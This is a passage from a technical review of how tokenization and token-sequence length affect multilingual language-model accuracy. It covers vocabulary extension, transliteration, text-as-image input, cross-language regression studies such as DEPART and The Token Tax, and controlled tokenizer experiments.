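Splitting a text into fewer tokens is harder than splitting it into more, because the standard tokenization is usually close to the shortest that the vocabulary allows. Researchers therefore have to add tokens to the vocabulary. A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, so each new token needs one too.

Churchill and Skiena tried to create embeddings for new tokens without training. For 12 languages, they gave Llama 3.2 1B a single token for each character that its tokenizer splits into several tokens. They tested several ways of calculating the new embedding, and taking the mean of the original tokens' embeddings worked best on average.

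They then ran the same sentences through the model with the old and new tokens and compared its final internal states. A score of 1 means the two averaged states point in the same direction. The average score was 0.81, with 0.98 for Chinese, 0.87 for Hindi, 0.77 for Telugu and 0.62 for Amharic.

These figures show that the model often processes the shortened text similarly, but not whether it answers questions equally well. As Churchill and Skiena point out, a model that treated every sentence identically would score 1. The low Amharic figure suggests that untrained tokens may lose a lot of information in a language that badly needs shorter sequences. Averaging also discards the order of the pieces, which distinguishes some characters.

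When the model writes with the new tokens, it may also divide its probability between a new token and the first of the old pieces, leaving a wrong token more likely than either. One remedy Churchill and Skiena propose is to use the new tokens only for reading.

### Adding tokens with further training

Most projects that extend a vocabulary also train the model on more text, so that it can learn the new embeddings. The added tokens can make sequences much shorter. *Beyond Initialization Loss*, a 2026 study of Hindi, used an Nvidia model in which only 1,569 of the 131,072 tokens in the vocabulary contained Devanagari characters. Adding Hindi tokens reduced fertility from 1.95 to 1.25 tokens per word.

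Purason and colleagues developed a better way to choose new tokens for an existing tokenizer. The usual approach is to train a separate tokenizer on the new language and copy its tokens into the old vocabulary. Some of these tokens go unused because the old merges still run first. If the old tokenizer cuts "information" into "inform" and "ation", adding "infor" and "mation" changes nothing. Purason and colleagues instead continued the original merging procedure on text in the new language. Averaged across 70 languages, this packed up to 9.6% more text into each token than the usual approach did with the same number of new tokens.

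Their test on Estonian separates savings in length from gains in accuracy especially well. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 on the same 24 billion characters of text, half Estonian and half English. One copy kept its original tokenizer. In another, they replaced 16,000 little-used tokens with Estonian ones, which cut the number of tokens in Estonian text by about 41% and left the count for English unchanged. The table gives Estonian scores for the 3-billion-weight version. Translation quality is measured by COMET, a separate model that rates translations, and its scores are multiplied by 100. The other scores are percentages.

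| Test | Before further training | Further training, original tokenizer | Further training, extended tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what a word refers to | 53.0 | 65.1 | 63.1 |
| Questions about a passage | 44.1 | 52.9 | 48.7 |
| Sorting texts by topic | 74.5 | 80.9 | 78.4 |
| Commonsense questions | 55.4 | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| Translation from English | 63.5 | 83.5 | 82.2 |

More Estonian text helped a lot, but shorter sequences did not improve results further. The extended model did slightly worse on four of the five tests, though most of these differences are within the margin of error. In the version with 1 billion weights, the two tokenizers performed about the same. The new tokens did have one clear benefit, which was to cut training time by 26%.

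This is good evidence that sequence length itself has little effect on accuracy when the amount of text is equal, at least for a language like Estonian. It isn't decisive, because the extended model also had to learn 16,000 new embeddings, which could have cancelled out a small benefit from shorter sequences. Estonian also uses Latin letters, and its sequences were not extremely long even with the original tokenizer, which averaged 2.64 bytes per token for Estonian and 4.86 for English.

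*Omnilingual MT* reports much better results from a larger vocabulary extension. The 2026 project doubled the vocabulary of Llama 3.2 1B to 256,000 tokens, which reduced the average sentence from 80.7 tokens to 44.8 across 212 languages. The researchers then trained the original and extended models for the same number of steps on the same data mixture. These are the two models' chrF++ scores for translation.

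| Resources of the other language | From English, original | From English, extended | Into English, original | Into English, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 39.0 | 41.2 | 54.1 | 54.8 |
| Middle | 17.0 | 23.2 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| Low | 12.2 | 16.7 | 31.0 | 33.6 |
| Very low | 12.7 | 15.5 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| All | 17.8 | 22.5 | 35.9 | 38.7 |

The extended model did better at every level, but it was probably trained on more text in the same number of steps. The project packed its training text into sequences with a fixed maximum number of tokens, so a model that uses fewer tokens per sentence gets through more sentences per step, up to about 1.8 times as many at these averages. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra text. That would fit the Estonian result, where the amount of text was the same and the gain disappeared. The two studies also differ in their languages and in the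 size of the extension, so the extra text may not fully explain why their results differ.

The gains were larger when the model translated from English, where the new tokens shorten what it has to write, than when it translated into English, where they shorten what it has to read. Long sequences may therefore hinder writing a language more than understanding it, although the extra training text could also have improved writing more than understanding.

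### Writing a language in Latin letters

Transliteration shortens token sequences without adding new tokens to the vocabulary. When a program rewrites Hindi in Latin letters, for instance, the model uses tokens it already has for English and other languages. In *RomanSetu* (2024), Husain, Dabre and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B in five Indian languages. Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, fell from 7.36 to 2.98 in Hindi, from 12.11 to 4.89 in Tamil and from 18.44 to 3.39 in Gujarati.

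They tested the model before and after further training on the same documents, written in either the native script or Latin letters. The table gives 3-shot scores averaged over the languages. Translation is scored in chrF, which is similar to chrF++, and MMLU in per cent correct. The other tasks are scored in F1, which penalises both missed answers and false alarms, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Untrained, native script | Untrained, Latin letters | Further trained, native script | Further trained, Latin letters |
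|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | 23.4 | 23.5 | 37.1 | 41.6 |
| Translation from English | 14.3 | 12.0 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| Sentiment | 44.3 | 43.7 | 87.3 | 92.8 |
| Natural language inference | 21.1 | 31.2 | 35.8 | 37.3 |
| Cause and effect | 25.4 | 8.1 | 35.0 | 18.8 |
| MMLU questions | 27.4 | 27.5 | 29.0 | 31.1 |

"Untrained" here means only that the model had no further training. Without it, the model translated into English about equally badly from either script, although the Latin version needed less than half as many tokens. Most of its other scores are near or below chance, so little can be concluded from them. Husain and colleagues also scored the classification tasks by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, and the tokenizer can directly affect the results of that comparison.

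After further training, the model did clearly better at translation and sentiment tasks when the text was in Latin letters. Shorter sequences could explain this, but so could the script. The model had learned English in Latin letters, and its training data may have included Hindi or Tamil that people had typed informally in the same script. In four of the five languages, the model represented a sentence more like its English translation when the sentence was in Latin letters. Models also seem to represent words in Latin letters internally before producing them in a native script, which *RomanLens* (2025) found in six of seven languages.

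If long sequences made demonstrations less useful, extra demonstrations should help more in Latin letters, where the sequences are shorter. The results show no consistent sign of this. Going from one demonstration to three raised the original model's scores for translation into English by 1.0 points in both scripts. In the further-trained models, the same change raised sentiment scores by 16.7 points in the native script and 4.4 in Latin letters, though the Latin-letter model had less room to improve.

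Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Role of Transliteration in In-Context Learning for Low-resource Languages*, compared few-shot prompts in the original script with prompts transliterated into Latin letters. They added a third condition that included both versions, so its prompts were always the longest. They tested six models, four of which appear below, on labelling names with three demonstrations and on sorting texts by topic with seven.

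| Model | Names, original | Names, Latin | Names, both | Topics, original | Topics, Latin | Topics, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8 | 67.9 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 21.6 | 48.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.5 | 71.5 | 67.7 | 50.6 | 33.2 | 48.6 |
| BLOOM 7B | 65.6 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 53.5 | 24.3 | 53.2 |
| BLOOM 1B | 51.6 | 56.5 | 64.0 | 42.4 | 22.0 | 43.8 |

Replacing the original script with Latin letters helped a little with names, which often look similar across languages once they share a script, but lowered scores on topics by 16 to 29 points across the six models. Adding the original script back made the prompts longer but recovered at least half of the loss in every model, and Llama 2 did best with the longest prompt. The information in the text evidently mattered more here than its length. Transliteration can remove distinctions that the original spelling makes, and a model may never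 have seen the language written in Latin letters.

Training from the start on Latin letters would remove the unfamiliarity. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) reports that models trained this way on a single language scored only about 0.5% to 1.3% lower on average than models trained on the native script. These were encoder models, which analyse text but don't write it.

### Reading text as images

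A model that accepts images can read text without using text tokens. Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *See the Text*, built SeeTok, which draws the text as a long, thin image. The model's vision encoder, which processes images, divides the image into small squares and combines each group of four into one visual token. The number of tokens depends on how much space the writing takes up rather than on the merges a tokenizer has learned. The model still writes its answers in text tokens.

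The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5‑VL 3B on the same translations into English, giving one the source sentences as text and the other as images. Across eight low-resource languages, including Georgian, Kyrgyz and Malagasy, images needed 7.85 times fewer tokens than text on average, and translation quality was higher with images. The table compares the average scores for these eight languages with results for five languages that have more resources, again using COMET scores multiplied by 100.

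| Source language | Tokens per word, text | Tokens per word, images | Quality, text | Quality, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.89 | 0.42 | 67.9 | 65.6 |
| Czech | 2.81 | 0.38 | 62.1 | 64.9 |
| Icelandic | 2.71 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 55.0 |
| Chinese | 1.09 | 0.21 | 58.1 | 68.9 |
| Russian | 2.53 | 0.49 | 65.3 | 71.4 |
| Average of eight low-resource languages | 3.88 | 0.48 | 54.8 | 58.1 |

Xing and colleagues attribute the gain in the low-resource languages to shorter sequences. But the gains in the other five languages don't match the reductions in length. Czech and Icelandic had the largest reductions, at more than sevenfold, but gained only 2.8 and 1.1 points. Chinese had the fewest text tokens per word and gained 10.8 points. Something else about reading images must have helped, at least in Chinese.

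Presenting text as images changes much more than sequence length. The vision encoder does a good deal of processing before the language model receives anything. It has its own training on pictures of text and may handle some scripts better than others. *ImgMT* (2026) tested several models and found that the quality of translation from images depended on the source language and its writing system.

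The method also needs fine-tuning. On five English tests, switching from text to images lowered the original model's average from 37.3 to 27.3. Fine-tuning on images raised the average to 37.8, but the fine-tuned model scored 52.5% on MMLU, compared with 61.9% for the original model reading text. On the one few-shot test, which covered sentiment and used five demonstrations, the score rose from 28.8% with text to 44.4% with images, but the comparison is uneven because only the model reading images was fine-tuned.

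Li, Lan and Zhou (2025), in *Text or Pixels?*, gave models long English texts as a single image, solely to save tokens. This often cut the number of tokens by nearly half without lowering scores on a retrieval test or a summarisation test.

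## Statistical studies of sequence length and accuracy

Researchers can also look for an effect of sequence length without changing a model or its input, by comparing scores across many languages. Models usually score lower in languages with longer token sequences, but it is much harder to work out how much of that pattern remains after accounting for training data, script and structure.

### Correlations in GPT‑3.5

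In *MEGA*, Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues (2023) made one of the first large comparisons of this kind. They tested several models, including OpenAI's GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4, on 16 datasets covering 70 languages. Most prompts had eight demonstrations, or four where the texts were long.

The team then compared GPT‑3.5 Turbo's scores with two properties of each language. On six tasks, scores were clearly lower in languages with higher fertility, with correlations stronger than −0.7. On four tasks, scores were significantly higher in languages with more training text. OpenAI had not published the mix of languages in GPT‑3.5's training data, so the team used the figures for GPT‑3.

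Ahuja and colleagues noted that fertility and training data are probably correlated, and looked for a case where only one of them differed. OpenAI's tokenizer had similar fertility in French and Japanese, yet GPT‑3.5 Turbo scored 72.1% in French and 67% in Japanese on a paraphrase test. GPT‑3's training data contained about 3.5 billion tokens of French and 214 million of Japanese, which could explain the difference. One pair of languages is weak evidence, though, and the Japanese token count may be too low, because the published statistics count words and Japanese doesn't put spaces between them.

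Sequence length directly caused a problem in one part of the study. An older GPT‑3.5 model, text-davinci-003, could take only 4,096 tokens, so Ahuja and colleagues used a search step to select part of each long passage before asking questions about it. The search worked poorly in low-resource languages, and they partly blame it for that model's low scores.

### Fifty regressions on African languages

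A later study of African languages tested the link between fertility and accuracy much more systematically. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, gave 11 models zero-shot exam questions in 16 African languages. The questions covered elementary maths, global facts, geography, microeconomics and international law. For the ten models whose tokenizers they could examine, the researchers fitted a straight line for each subject:

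accuracy = intercept + slope × fertility

For Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, the fitted line has an intercept of 95.3% and a slope of −18.5 points for each additional token per word. It predicts a score of 58.3% in a language with two tokens per word and 39.8% in a language with three.

All 50 slopes were negative, and 24 were statistically significant at the 5% level. If fertility and accuracy were unrelated, about two or three of the 50 tests would still be significant at that level by chance. Lundin and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Each slope has a p-value, which is the probability of a slope at least that steep if fertility and accuracy were unrelated. The correction sorts the 50 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in place *k* with a limit of 0.05 × *k* ÷ 50. The twelfth p-value, 0.012, met its limit of 0.012. The thirteenth, 0.014,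 was above its limit of 0.013, and all the larger ones were above theirs, which left 12 significant results.

The table sorts the results by model. The average slope is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each extra token per word.

| Model | Average slope | Significant subjects, out of 5 | Still significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi‑4 | −11.7 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −11.3 | 5 | 3 |
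| Llama 3.1 405B | −11.0 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT‑4o | −10.8 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek‑V3 | −8.9 | 2 | 1 |
| Aya 23 35B | −8.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Pixtral 12B | −7.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −5.8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek‑R1 | −5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −4.9 | 1 | 0 |

A slope can be steep without being statistically significant. GPT‑4o's slopes are about as steep as Llama's but much less certain, probably because fertility varies less across these languages with GPT‑4o's tokenizer.

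The two DeepSeek models share a tokenizer, so the same question has the same number of tokens on both. R1, the reasoning model, has the flatter slope of accuracy against fertility in four of the five subjects. The number of tokens in a question therefore does not by itself determine how much accuracy drops in high-fertility languages.

In the 50 regressions by Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the slopes were consistent in direction, but fertility accounted for anywhere from none to 52% of the variation in accuracy, and for less than 10% in 14 of the regressions. Some of the difference between regressions may be noise, since each score is based on only about 100 questions and has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Lundin and colleagues wrote in their March 2026 abstract that fertility "reliably predicts accuracy", but in a November 2026 revision they removed "reliably" and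 gave the numbers of significant slopes instead.

The 50 regressions all use the same few languages, so they are also not independent evidence. Confounding with training data could therefore make every slope negative. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge this and think the relationship probably reflects both tokenization and data availability. But elsewhere in the March version they attribute much of the gap to tokenization "rather than model capability limitations", which regressions with fertility as their only predictor can't show.

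It is also unclear which languages the regressions include, though this matters less. The published statistics are consistent with 17 data points in each regression, not 16. If the extra point is English or French, it probably makes the slopes steeper, because both languages have low fertility and high scores.

### Bengali on four tokenizers

Comparing tokenizers within one language avoids some of these problems, because the script and grammar stay the same. In *Script Fragmentation and Format*, Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025) machine-translated eight English benchmarks into Bengali and tested ten open models on both versions, without demonstrations. Average accuracy, as judged by another language model, was 79% in English and 63% in Bengali.

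Across combinations of model and test, the correlation between fertility and score was −0.23, so fertility accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores. Bhowmik and colleagues do not interpret even this as an effect on performance. The models differ in family and size, and the tests differ in difficulty. The ten models also use only four vocabularies between them, so the same fertility values recur and the effective sample is much smaller than the number of combinations.

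Some individual results are more informative than the correlation. The table gives average scores in per cent for four of the models.

| Model | Tokens per Bengali word | English | Bengali | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.9 | 65.7 | 35.3 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4.0 | 80.6 | 68.1 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.9 | 84.3 | 74.8 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek‑R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 7.9 | 93.5 | 87.9 | 5.7 |

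The two Llama models and the DeepSeek model split Bengali into the same tokens, but their accuracy gaps range from about 6 to 30 points. A larger or better-trained model can evidently overcome most of the disadvantage without shorter sequences. Mistral Small uses about half as many tokens, but its gap is larger than those of the two 70-billion-parameter models. Because Mistral Small is also a smaller model, the comparison doesn't rule out some benefit from its tokenizer.

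The study also shows how much the scoring method can distort a correlation. Qwen2.5 72B's gap is 8.9 points when the judge marks its answers, but 29.5 points when software accepts only replies that begin with a correctly formatted answer. The model used an invalid format in 24.7% of its Bengali replies and 0.9% of its English ones. A statistical study that used strict scoring would count those formatting failures as a difference in ability.

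### Holding training data fixed by calculation

When two possible causes go together, a partial correlation estimates the relationship between one of them and the outcome with the other held fixed. Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose that across a set of languages,

- fertility and accuracy correlate at *a* = −0.60
- training data and accuracy correlate at *b* = 0.75
- fertility and training data correlate at *c* = −0.70.

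The partial correlation between fertility and accuracy, with training data held fixed, is

(*a* − *b* × *c*) ÷ √((1 − *b*²) × (1 − *c*²))

The product *b* × *c* is −0.525, the correlation we'd expect between fertility and accuracy if training data fully explained their relationship. Subtracting it from −0.60 leaves −0.075, and dividing that by the square root, 0.472, gives a partial correlation of about −0.16. Fertility seemed to account for 36% of the variation in accuracy, but it accounts for less than 3% of the variation that training data leaves unexplained.

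The accuracy of this calculation depends on how well training data is measured. Most developers don't publish how much text they used in each language, so researchers rely on substitutes such as the size of each language's Wikipedia. Suppose, in the same invented example, that the substitute correlates at 0.80 with the true amount and that its errors are random. Then *b* is measured as 0.60 and *c* as −0.56, and the partial correlation is −0.40. Most of that is the effect of training data that the substitute failed to capture, but it would look like an effect of fertility.

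### Tokenizer measures compared with Wikipedia size

*TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) used partial correlations and a related kind of regression to analyze 77 5-shot scores from *MMLU-ProX*, covering seven models in 11 languages. With model size held fixed, the partial correlation between fertility and score was −0.36.

Chiu then fitted a regression that also accounts for differences in general ability between models. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for an increase of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in each tokenizer measure. The last column shows whether the effect was still significant after Chiu added the number of Wikipedia articles in each language to the regression.

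| Tokenizer measure | Change in score | Significant with Wikipedia size added |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words kept as a single token | +5.7 | yes |
| Characters per token | +5.0 | yes |
| Tokens per character, relative to English | −4.3 | yes |
| Fertility | −1.3 | no |

Fertility, the number of tokens per word, was not quite statistically significant even before Chiu added Wikipedia size to the analysis. The measure may be at fault, since Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words. The software therefore counts whole phrases as words, and even one of the better tokenizers appears to use 37 tokens per Japanese "word".

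The measures that remained significant, tokens per character and the share of whole words, don't quite capture sequence length either. The first shows how finely a tokenizer splits a language's text, and the second shows how many of the language's words are in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Qwen2.5's tokenizer uses 2.4 times as many tokens per character for Chinese as for English, but a Chinese text has far fewer characters than its English equivalent, so their total token counts are much closer. Chiu's results are therefore at least as consistent with an effect of bad splits as with an effect of long sequences.

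The results are also consistent with an effect of training data. A tokenizer keeps many whole words in a language when its developers had plenty of text in that language, so the share of words kept whole may reflect the model's actual training data better than Wikipedia size does. The two measures correlate at 0.77. When Chiu replaced Wikipedia size with the share of the vocabulary devoted to each language's script, fertility became clearly significant, so the result for fertility depends on which measure stands in for training data. Chiu describes the evidence as partly confounded with training data.

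The statistical certainty is probably exaggerated as well. Chiu's regression accounts for the similarity between scores from the same model, but not between scores in the same language, so it treats seven scores in Hindi much like scores in seven languages. However, leaving out any one language changed the effect of whole words only slightly, to between 4.9 and 6.0 points, so no single language produces the effect.

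Chiu also compared five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which share a tokenizer and a mix of training data. A tenfold increase in size raised the score by 34.9 points in English, where the vocabulary contains 64% of words whole, and by 25.8 points in Hindi, where it contains 4%. Across the 11 languages, the gain from size correlated with the share of whole words at 0.91, or 0.78 after controlling for Wikipedia size. Chiu calls this a controlled experiment, but all the models used the same tokenizer, so the comparison is still between languages that also differ in other ways.

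In English alone, none of Chiu's tokenizer measures predicted the scores of 22 models. Most of the models' tokenizers split English similarly, into 1.4 to 1.7 tokens per word, so the test was unlikely to detect an effect. The only firm conclusion is that ordinary differences in English tokenization affect scores much less than other differences between models.

### Dividing up the gap between languages

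*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough statistical study so far, and considers training data, script, structure and fertility together. It tested seven open models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. Nine benchmarks of knowledge and understanding were analysed separately from six of reasoning, which include maths and commonsense questions.

The first analysis showed that the gaps were systematic. On every benchmark, the same languages tended to be harder for all seven models, more consistently than chance could explain.

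The next step was a hierarchical regression, which treats each score as a sum of parts:

score = overall average + benchmark effect + language effect + model effect + noise

In a made-up example, the overall average is 55%, an easy benchmark adds 10 points, a strong model adds 8, and the language subtracts 12, so the expected score is 61%. The regression estimates all these effects at once. It is hierarchical because it treats the languages as members of one group, so a language with few scores gets an estimate closer to the group's average.

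In this simple version, the language effects had a standard deviation of 7.8 points on understanding and 8.8 on reasoning. These are the typical gaps between languages when the model and benchmark are the same.

Uppadhyay and colleagues then added facts about each language: a resource class from 1 to 5, its script, its family, and its distance from English in grammar, sounds and geography. The standard deviation that remained was 3.5 points on understanding and 2.1 on reasoning. The share of the variation that the added facts explain is

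1 − (remaining standard deviation ÷ original standard deviation)²

The full calculation gives 79% and 92%, the study's main result, while the rounded figures give 80% and 94%. In the discussion, Uppadhyay and colleagues list similarity to English inside the model among the features that explain these percentages, but the regression that produced them includes neither that similarity nor fertility.

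The percentages may overstate how much script and family matter, because the two together can almost identify a language. The paper's glossary lists about 18 scripts and 19 families for 63 languages. Where a script has only one language in the data, the regression can give that script whatever value fits the language's scores, which doesn't reveal a cause. This problem was extreme when the researchers tried the same analysis on text generation in 12 Indian languages. Nine of the ten scripts had only one language each, and the result was meaningless, so they left it out of the main analysis.

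Script also influences tokenization. If languages in the Ethiopic script score lower because tokenizers split their words into bytes, that loss would appear in this regression as an effect of script. The 79% and 92% may therefore include part of tokenization's effect, so they can't be treated as a competing explanation.

### Fertility in the full regression

In the last step, Uppadhyay and colleagues added two factors to the regression, fertility and the similarity between a language model's internal states for each language and for English. They measured this similarity halfway through the model's layers, using translations of the same sentences. The table shows the effect of raising each factor by one standard deviation, in percentage points. According to the regression, each range has a 90% probability of containing the true value.

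| Factor | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to English inside the model | +6.5 (5.1 to 7.9) | +9.4 (7.4 to 11.6) |
| Resource class | +2.2 (−0.5 to 5.0) | +3.7 (0.2 to 7.0) |
| Fertility | −2.1 (−5.0 to 0.5) | −5.1 (−11.2 to 0.7) |
| Distance from English in grammar | −1.2 (−4.5 to 2.0) | +2.5 (−1.5 to 7.0) |
| Distance from English in sounds | +0.9 (−0.4 to 2.0) | +0.7 (−1.2 to 3.0) |
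| Geographic distance from English | −1.1 (−4.1 to 2.0) | −0.7 (−4.4 to 3.0) |

Fertility has no clear average effect, since both of its ranges include zero, but this doesn't rule out an effect. On reasoning, its best estimate is larger than the one for resource class, and its range only just reaches zero. The three measures of distance from English have no clear effect either, but they overlap with script and language family, which would absorb some of their effect.

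The researchers also let the effect of fertility differ from model to model. These differences account for 12.1% of the total variation in reasoning scores, but only 1.4% of the total variation in understanding scores. The 12.1% is not comparable with the earlier 92%, because the total now includes differences between models as well as between languages.

In Uppadhyay and colleagues' study, the average effect of fertility on reasoning scores is −5.1 points, and individual models typically differ from that average by about 5.8 points. If those differences follow a bell curve, fertility would lower scores in about four models out of five. This estimate is rough because it comes from only seven models, some of which share a tokenizer. Uppadhyay and colleagues interpret their results a little differently, concluding that fertility hurts some models badly and others hardly at all, and that these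 effects average out to zero.

The differences between models might come from their training data rather than tokenization. Two of the seven models come from Sarvam, an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages, and others had different training mixes. Suppose two models' tokenizers both split Telugu into many tokens, but one model was trained on much less Telugu text. That model would do worse in this high-fertility language because of its training data, but the regression would show a stronger effect of fertility. The regression doesn't account for how much text in each language each model was trained on, and fertility is the only factor whose effect can vary by model.

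The analysis measures data volume only by a language's resource class, which is the same for all seven models. The classes come from the same rough 2020 classification as the resource labels in *MMLU-ProX*. The paper's appendix describes English as the only language in the top class, but the original classification puts seven languages there. As in the example with an imprecise substitute, such a rough measure could lead the analysis to attribute part of the effect of training data to fertility.

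### When a control hides the effect

Controlling for similarity to English could distort the result in the other direction. If a tokenizer breaks Telugu words into meaningless pieces, the model may represent Telugu sentences less like their English versions and therefore answer less accurately. Similarity would then be a mediator, and holding it fixed would remove that part of the harm from the estimated effect of fertility.

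Controlling for a mediator can hide an effect completely. In another invented example, fertility and accuracy again correlate at −0.60, similarity and accuracy at 0.75, and fertility and similarity at −0.80. The product of the last two is also −0.60, so the partial correlation between fertility and accuracy, with similarity held fixed, is zero. If high fertility had caused all of the low similarity, it would be responsible for the whole loss of accuracy, but the regression would still show no effect. The arithmetic is the same whether similarity is a confounder or a mediator, so we need outside knowledge to determine which it is.

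In tests by Husain and colleagues, writing Indian languages in Latin letters usually brought Llama 2's representations of them closer to those of English. This changes the script as well as the tokenization, but other experiments also suggest that the tokenizer can affect how similar a language's representations are to those of English.

In *DEPART*, adding fertility and similarity to the regression reduced the estimated effect of resource class from 3.8 to 2.2 points on understanding and from 5.7 to 3.7 on reasoning. Uppadhyay and colleagues attribute this to overlap between resource level and similarity. More training text probably makes a model's internal states more similar across languages, so the regression counts part of the effect of data as an effect of similarity. The estimated effect of fertility may have shrunk in the same way, but we can't tell because none of the three regressions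 includes fertility without similarity.

Similarity may also be partly a result of competence rather than a cause. A model that understands a Swahili sentence well should represent it much like the English version, because the two mean the same thing. In that case, similarity would predict accuracy mostly because models do better in languages they understand. Low similarity would still be a useful warning sign for developers, since they can measure similarity without running a benchmark in every language.

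Uppadhyay and colleagues checked the ranking of factors with a different statistical method, based on decision trees. Similarity was again the strongest language-related factor, and fertility ranked above resource class on both kinds of task. They used the same data and list of factors, so the problem with similarity applies here too.

### Script and resources when length varies little

Sequence length depends mainly on the language of a question, so it can't easily explain differences in accuracy that depend on where the answer comes from. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) studied such differences using questions about local facts. Each fact has a source language, in which text about it is most likely to exist. A question about a Serbian monastery, for example, could be asked in Serbian, English or Hindi.

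One study tested five reasoning models and fitted a regression to predict whether each answer was right. The regression included the model, the source language of the fact, and the model's score on a reading test in the question's language, which served as a proxy for its general ability in that language. It also included whether the two languages shared a script, belonged to the same family, or were the same.

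Sharing a script raised accuracy by 12.1 points on one benchmark and 13.3 on the other. After accounting for script, neither sharing a language family nor being the same language made a significant difference. This is some evidence that language distance is not the main obstacle, at least for recalling facts, though language family is a crude measure of distance.

The regression has no term for fertility or data volume. The reading score would capture much of the effect of both, since each could make a model worse at reading a language, so the result can't show that long sequences are harmless. But a Hindi question takes about the same number of tokens whether the fact comes from a Hindi source or a Serbian one, so longer sequences are an unlikely explanation for the 12 or 13 points. Tokenization could still contribute in a way that doesn't depend on length. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest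 that languages with a common script share tokens, which would help a model connect a name in the question with the same name in its training data.

In a small experiment, the researchers began each model's reasoning with the key name in its original language. This raised average accuracy across three models by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and by 0.5 when they matched. Failure to recognise names therefore seems to cause some of the script gap, but the gain is much smaller than the full 12 points. Ambiguous spellings in the translated questions could explain more of the gap, because a rare name may have no agreed form in another script.

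*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about 2,660 languages, drawn from an atlas of grammar, such as how many consonants a language has. Every question was in English, and only the language's name changed between versions of a question, so sequence length stayed almost constant.

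In a sample of 100 well-documented languages, accuracy still correlated strongly with resource class (0.73 for GPT‑4o, 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.60 for Gemma 3 27B). Long token sequences can't have caused this, because the prompts were all in English and about equally long.

Arčon and colleagues used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to sort languages into three levels of accuracy. Its inputs were eight facts about each language, including resource class, Wikipedia size, family, region and structural similarity to English. Wikipedia size and the amount of annotated text predicted accuracy better than geography, family or sociolinguistic status did.

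These questions test factual knowledge about languages, which is different from the ability to use them. A model could describe Zulu grammar from English textbooks and still read Zulu badly. All three models also averaged less than the 53.9% they would have scored by always choosing the most common answer to each question. The best, GPT‑4o, averaged 36.7%.

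## Training identical models with different tokenizers

Correlations across languages can't separate the effect of long token sequences from that of scarce data, because the same languages tend to have both. Training models that differ only in their tokenizers avoids this problem. Suppose researchers train two models on the same text, some of it Tamil, and one tokenizer needs half as many tokens for Tamil as the other. If one model then does better in Tamil, the tokenizer must be the cause, because the supply of Tamil text and the distance between Tamil and English are the same for both models.

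This design also lets each model get used to its own tokens during training, so unfamiliar cuts no longer confuse the result.

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models of about a billion weights, each with a tokenizer taken from an existing model. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi, so the amount of text depended on the tokenizer. It was about 100 gigabytes with ByT5's tokenizer, which treats every byte as a token, and 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's. The researchers thought equal amounts of text would be worse, because some models would then train for many more steps than others. But if a tokenizer that needs fewer tokens for the same text improved these models, the benefit may come partly from the extra training text.

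### Bits per byte

Small models answer exam questions badly, so researchers often measure how well they predict text instead. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the actual next token a probability of 1/2, that token costs one bit, and if it gave it 1/8, the token costs three. Adding up these costs and dividing by the length of the text gives

bits per byte = −(log₂ *p*₁ + log₂ *p*₂ + … + log₂ *p*ₙ) ÷ *B*

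where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities of the text's tokens, each given the tokens before it, and *B* is the number of bytes in the text. Lower is better.

Dividing the total loss on a text by its length in bytes makes models with different tokenizers comparable. Suppose one model encodes "harvest" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/1,024, for a loss of 10 bits, or 1.43 bits per byte. Another splits it into "har" and "vest" and gives them probabilities of 1/256 and 1/2, for a loss of 8 + 1 = 9 bits, or 1.29 bits per byte. The second model predicted the word slightly better, but an average per token would exaggerate the difference, at 4.5 bits against 10.

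Bits per byte is not comparable across languages, because the same content takes more bytes in some languages than in others. In FLORES+, a set of sentences translated into many languages, the average sentence takes 124 bytes in Chinese, 159 in German and 356 in Bengali. A model that needed 150 bits to predict each sentence would score 1.21 bits per byte in Chinese, 0.94 in German and 0.42 in Bengali, though it predicted the content equally well in all three. Bits per sentence avoids this problem when the sentences are translations of one another.

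### Fifty-four tokenizers in 31 languages

Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, training a model with 1.27 billion weights with each of 54 tokenizers. They built 52 of the tokenizers and took the other two from Mistral and Llama 3. All had vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, but they differed in how they chose tokens, split text before merging, and encoded characters, and in what text they were built from.

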